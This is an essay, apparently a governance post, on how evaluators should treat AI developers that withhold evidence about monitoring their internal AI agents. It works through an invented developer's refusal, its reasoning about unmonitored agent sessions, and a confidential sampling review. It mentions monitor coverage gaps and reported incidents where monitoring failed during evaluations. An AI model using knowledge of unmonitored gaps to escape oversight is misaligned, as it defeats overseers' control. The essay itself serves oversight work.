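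Konrad and colleagues cite a review of documents on FDA-approved AI medical devices. Only 9% of the documents contained a study designed in advance to follow the device's performance after release. Many of the other devices may work well. A regulator that required such a study for clearance would catch some bad devices, but some patients would also lose good ones.

The burden may also favour companies that are good at paperwork. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that just rubber-stamp a decision. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This describes the purpose of safety cases well, but a company in a hurry to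 release a model may not write one that way.

Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases tend to rely on tests finding nothing wrong with the finished model. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not only because the aircraft passed flight tests. By this standard, a developer should be able to explain why it monitors some agents and not others, and when it made that decision.

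Evaluators can reduce the advantage of developers with good paperwork by also accepting demonstrations. A small developer with no compliance department could let an assessor start 20 harmless test agents in different parts of the company and see how many the monitors detect. An authority can also require less evidence for uses with lower stakes. Konrad and colleagues propose granting clearance for one use at a time, so an authority could let a developer's agents draft documentation while it waits for evidence about the training pipeline. A heavy burden of proof makes the most sense where an accident would be severe and hard to reverse.

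### Which response suits which decision?

An evaluator can mark a withheld item as unknown, give no credit for it, draw an adverse inference, treat a burden of proof as unmet, or impose a penalty. The best choice depends on what people will use the evaluation for.

| Decision | Suitable response | What it means for a developer that won't say how much it monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking developers | No credit | It gets no points for monitoring, with a mark that distinguishes "not disclosed" from "none" |
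| Estimating risk | Adverse inference, or unknown if the refusal tells the evaluator little | The estimate of its coverage falls by a stated amount, or stays where it was |
| Clearing a system for use | Burden of proof unmet | No clearance for uses that depend on monitoring, until it provides other evidence |
| Buying a system | Burden of proof unmet, for whatever the buyer relies on | It answers before signing, accepts a contract term or loses the sale |

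The no-credit rule suits a ranking because evaluators can apply it the same way to every company, but it would distort a risk estimate. An insurer that assumed a silent developer monitored nothing would usually charge it too much, though ignoring every refusal might lead the insurer to charge some developers too little.

Charnock and colleagues worry that developers will defend weak governance by pointing to competitors whose governance is weaker. That comparison is fair in a ranking, but it doesn't justify clearance, because being better than a careless competitor doesn't show that a risk is under control.

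A buyer has more freedom than a regulator. A hospital that wants software to format its newsletters can probably ignore the monitoring question, but a bank that lets a supplier's agents make payments shouldn't. If every supplier refuses to answer, the bank can limit what the agents may do or pay for its own monitoring.

A penalty makes sense only if the developer had a duty to answer, for example under a law or a contract. The evaluator can combine it with any of the other responses, as long as they report it separately.

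### A worked case

Larkfield is an invented AI developer with 900 employees. On 1 December, the publisher of a scorecard sends it ten questions, including this one:

> What share of your internal AI agents' sessions in November had a monitor that could alert a person during the session? What share did you check only afterwards, and what share did you never check? Please include coding, research, training runs, evaluations and tests by contractors. A range is enough for each share (under 50%, 50–90% or over 90%). If another measure suits your records better, please suggest it. We will publish the ranges but no breakdown by type of work. If you don't answer by 8 January, we will give no credit for this item and may draw our own conclusion, which we will show you before publication.

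The scorecard gives one point for live monitoring of more than 90% of sessions, half a point for 50–90%, and nothing below that.

Larkfield answered the other nine questions on 18 December, so it doesn't have a blanket policy of silence. It confirmed that it counts monitored and unmonitored sessions, but declined to give the share that is monitored, saying attackers could use it to find unmonitored agents. It gave this reason straight away, which makes the reason more credible. The reason would justify withholding a breakdown by type of work, but the publisher asked only for a range.

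The publisher explains this and offers a confidential review. Larkfield can choose one of three outside reviewers. That reviewer will spend a day at Larkfield's office under a non-disclosure agreement and report only the ranges. On 8 January Larkfield declines, because its security team is busy with a product release. It adds that live monitors cover all its coding agents.

This partial answer is useful because coding may be most of what Larkfield's agents do. But it leaves out evaluations, where OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitoring failed in the incidents they disclosed in July 2026. The publisher records the statement about coding and leaves the total as "not disclosed".

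The publisher then writes down the specific claim it might infer, that Larkfield monitored no more than 90% of its agents' sessions live in November. Assessors found that two of the five similar companies they inspected were at or below 90%, so the publisher starts from a probability of 40%. It guesses that a developer at or below 90% is two to four times as likely as one above 90% to respond as Larkfield did, which raises the probability to between 57% and 73%. The publisher counts the original refusal, the partial answer and the rejected review as one response.

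Next, the publisher looks for other evidence. Larkfield's published safety framework covers internal deployment only "in some cases", a phrase that also appears in OpenAI's *frontier governance framework* and is too vague to count either way. A former employee says that nobody monitored the research agents live, and that a program checked a sample of their transcripts each week. The publisher thinks it would be about twice as likely to hear this if coverage were 90% or less than if it were higher, so it raises its probability that coverage is 90% or less to between 73% and 84%. Two newspapers have quoted the same former employee, but this isn't additional evidence. Larkfield has reported no incidents, but a company with poor monitoring might not notice any.

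Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors without influencing an auditor's conclusions. The publisher sends Larkfield its draft with ten working days to reply. Larkfield says that the program checks transcripts daily, and the publisher adds this. Larkfield also asks it to remove the estimate, but offers no figure in its place, so the estimate stays. The finding appears on 2 February:

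> We rate Larkfield's live monitoring of internal agents as "not disclosed" (0 points out of 1). Larkfield says live monitors cover all its coding agents. It declined to give the share monitored across all its agents, citing security, and declined a confidential review, citing a lack of staff time. We estimate a 73–84% chance that it monitored no more than 90% of sessions live in November. This estimate relies on our guess about how often well-run developers refuse, and on a former employee's account that we couldn't confirm. Larkfield says it checks a sample of research transcripts daily. We have no evidence that an unmonitored agent caused harm, and we draw no conclusion about Larkfield's other safeguards.

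The publisher doesn't know whether Larkfield monitors its agents, so it doesn't claim that Larkfield fails to. It also keeps the score of zero separate from its estimate, so a reader who disagrees with the estimate can still use the score.

In May, Larkfield publishes its November figures. Live monitors covered 96% of sessions, staff or software checked another 3% afterwards, and nobody checked the remaining 1%. An outside assessor has confirmed the figures. Larkfield explains that its security team had feared attackers would easily identify such a small unmonitored group.

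The publisher gives Larkfield the full point, withdraws its estimate, and posts a correction where the original finding appeared. It leaves the dates of the request and refusal on the page, because those facts haven't changed. If Larkfield had published only its April figures, the publisher would have updated the current score but kept the estimate for November, since Larkfield might have extended its monitoring in between.

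One wrong estimate doesn't show that the publisher's method is bad. If the publisher makes many estimates of around 80%, about a fifth should turn out wrong. If half are wrong, it has probably underestimated how often well-run developers refuse. Counting the wrong estimates would give evaluators some of the data on refusals that they lack.

### If Larkfield accepts the confidential review

Suppose instead that Larkfield accepts the offer in January. It chooses a reviewer, who signs the non-disclosure agreement and spends a day at its office. Larkfield shows her a chart on which live monitors cover 96% of sessions, but the chart might leave out agents the monitoring system has never detected. So she picks 200 November sessions at random from Larkfield's computing records and looks for each one in the monitoring logs. She finds 192 of them, or 96%. Allowing for chance, the true share is probably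 between 92% and 98%.

She also sees which kinds of work the monitors miss, and agrees that publishing a list would help an attacker. The publisher reports:

> Live monitoring covered over 90% of internal agent sessions in November (1 point out of 1). An outside reviewer confirmed this from a random sample of 200 sessions. Larkfield withheld a breakdown by type of work. The reviewer has seen it and agrees that publishing it would create a security risk. She didn't test how well the monitors detect harmful behaviour.

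The publisher doesn't need to estimate coverage from Larkfield's behaviour, and it doesn't count the missing breakdown against the company. Larkfield also avoids having a wrong estimate stand for three months.

If the reviewer had found live monitoring of only 60% of sessions, Larkfield would have received half a point, more than it would get for refusing. At 30%, it would have received nothing, the same as for a refusal. But the evaluation would also have recorded a confirmed weakness, so Larkfield might have preferred to refuse.

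The publisher dates the finding and asks again after 90 days, or sooner if Larkfield starts using agents for a new kind of work. If Larkfield declines the second time, the publisher keeps the November figure on the page as a past result and asks what has changed.
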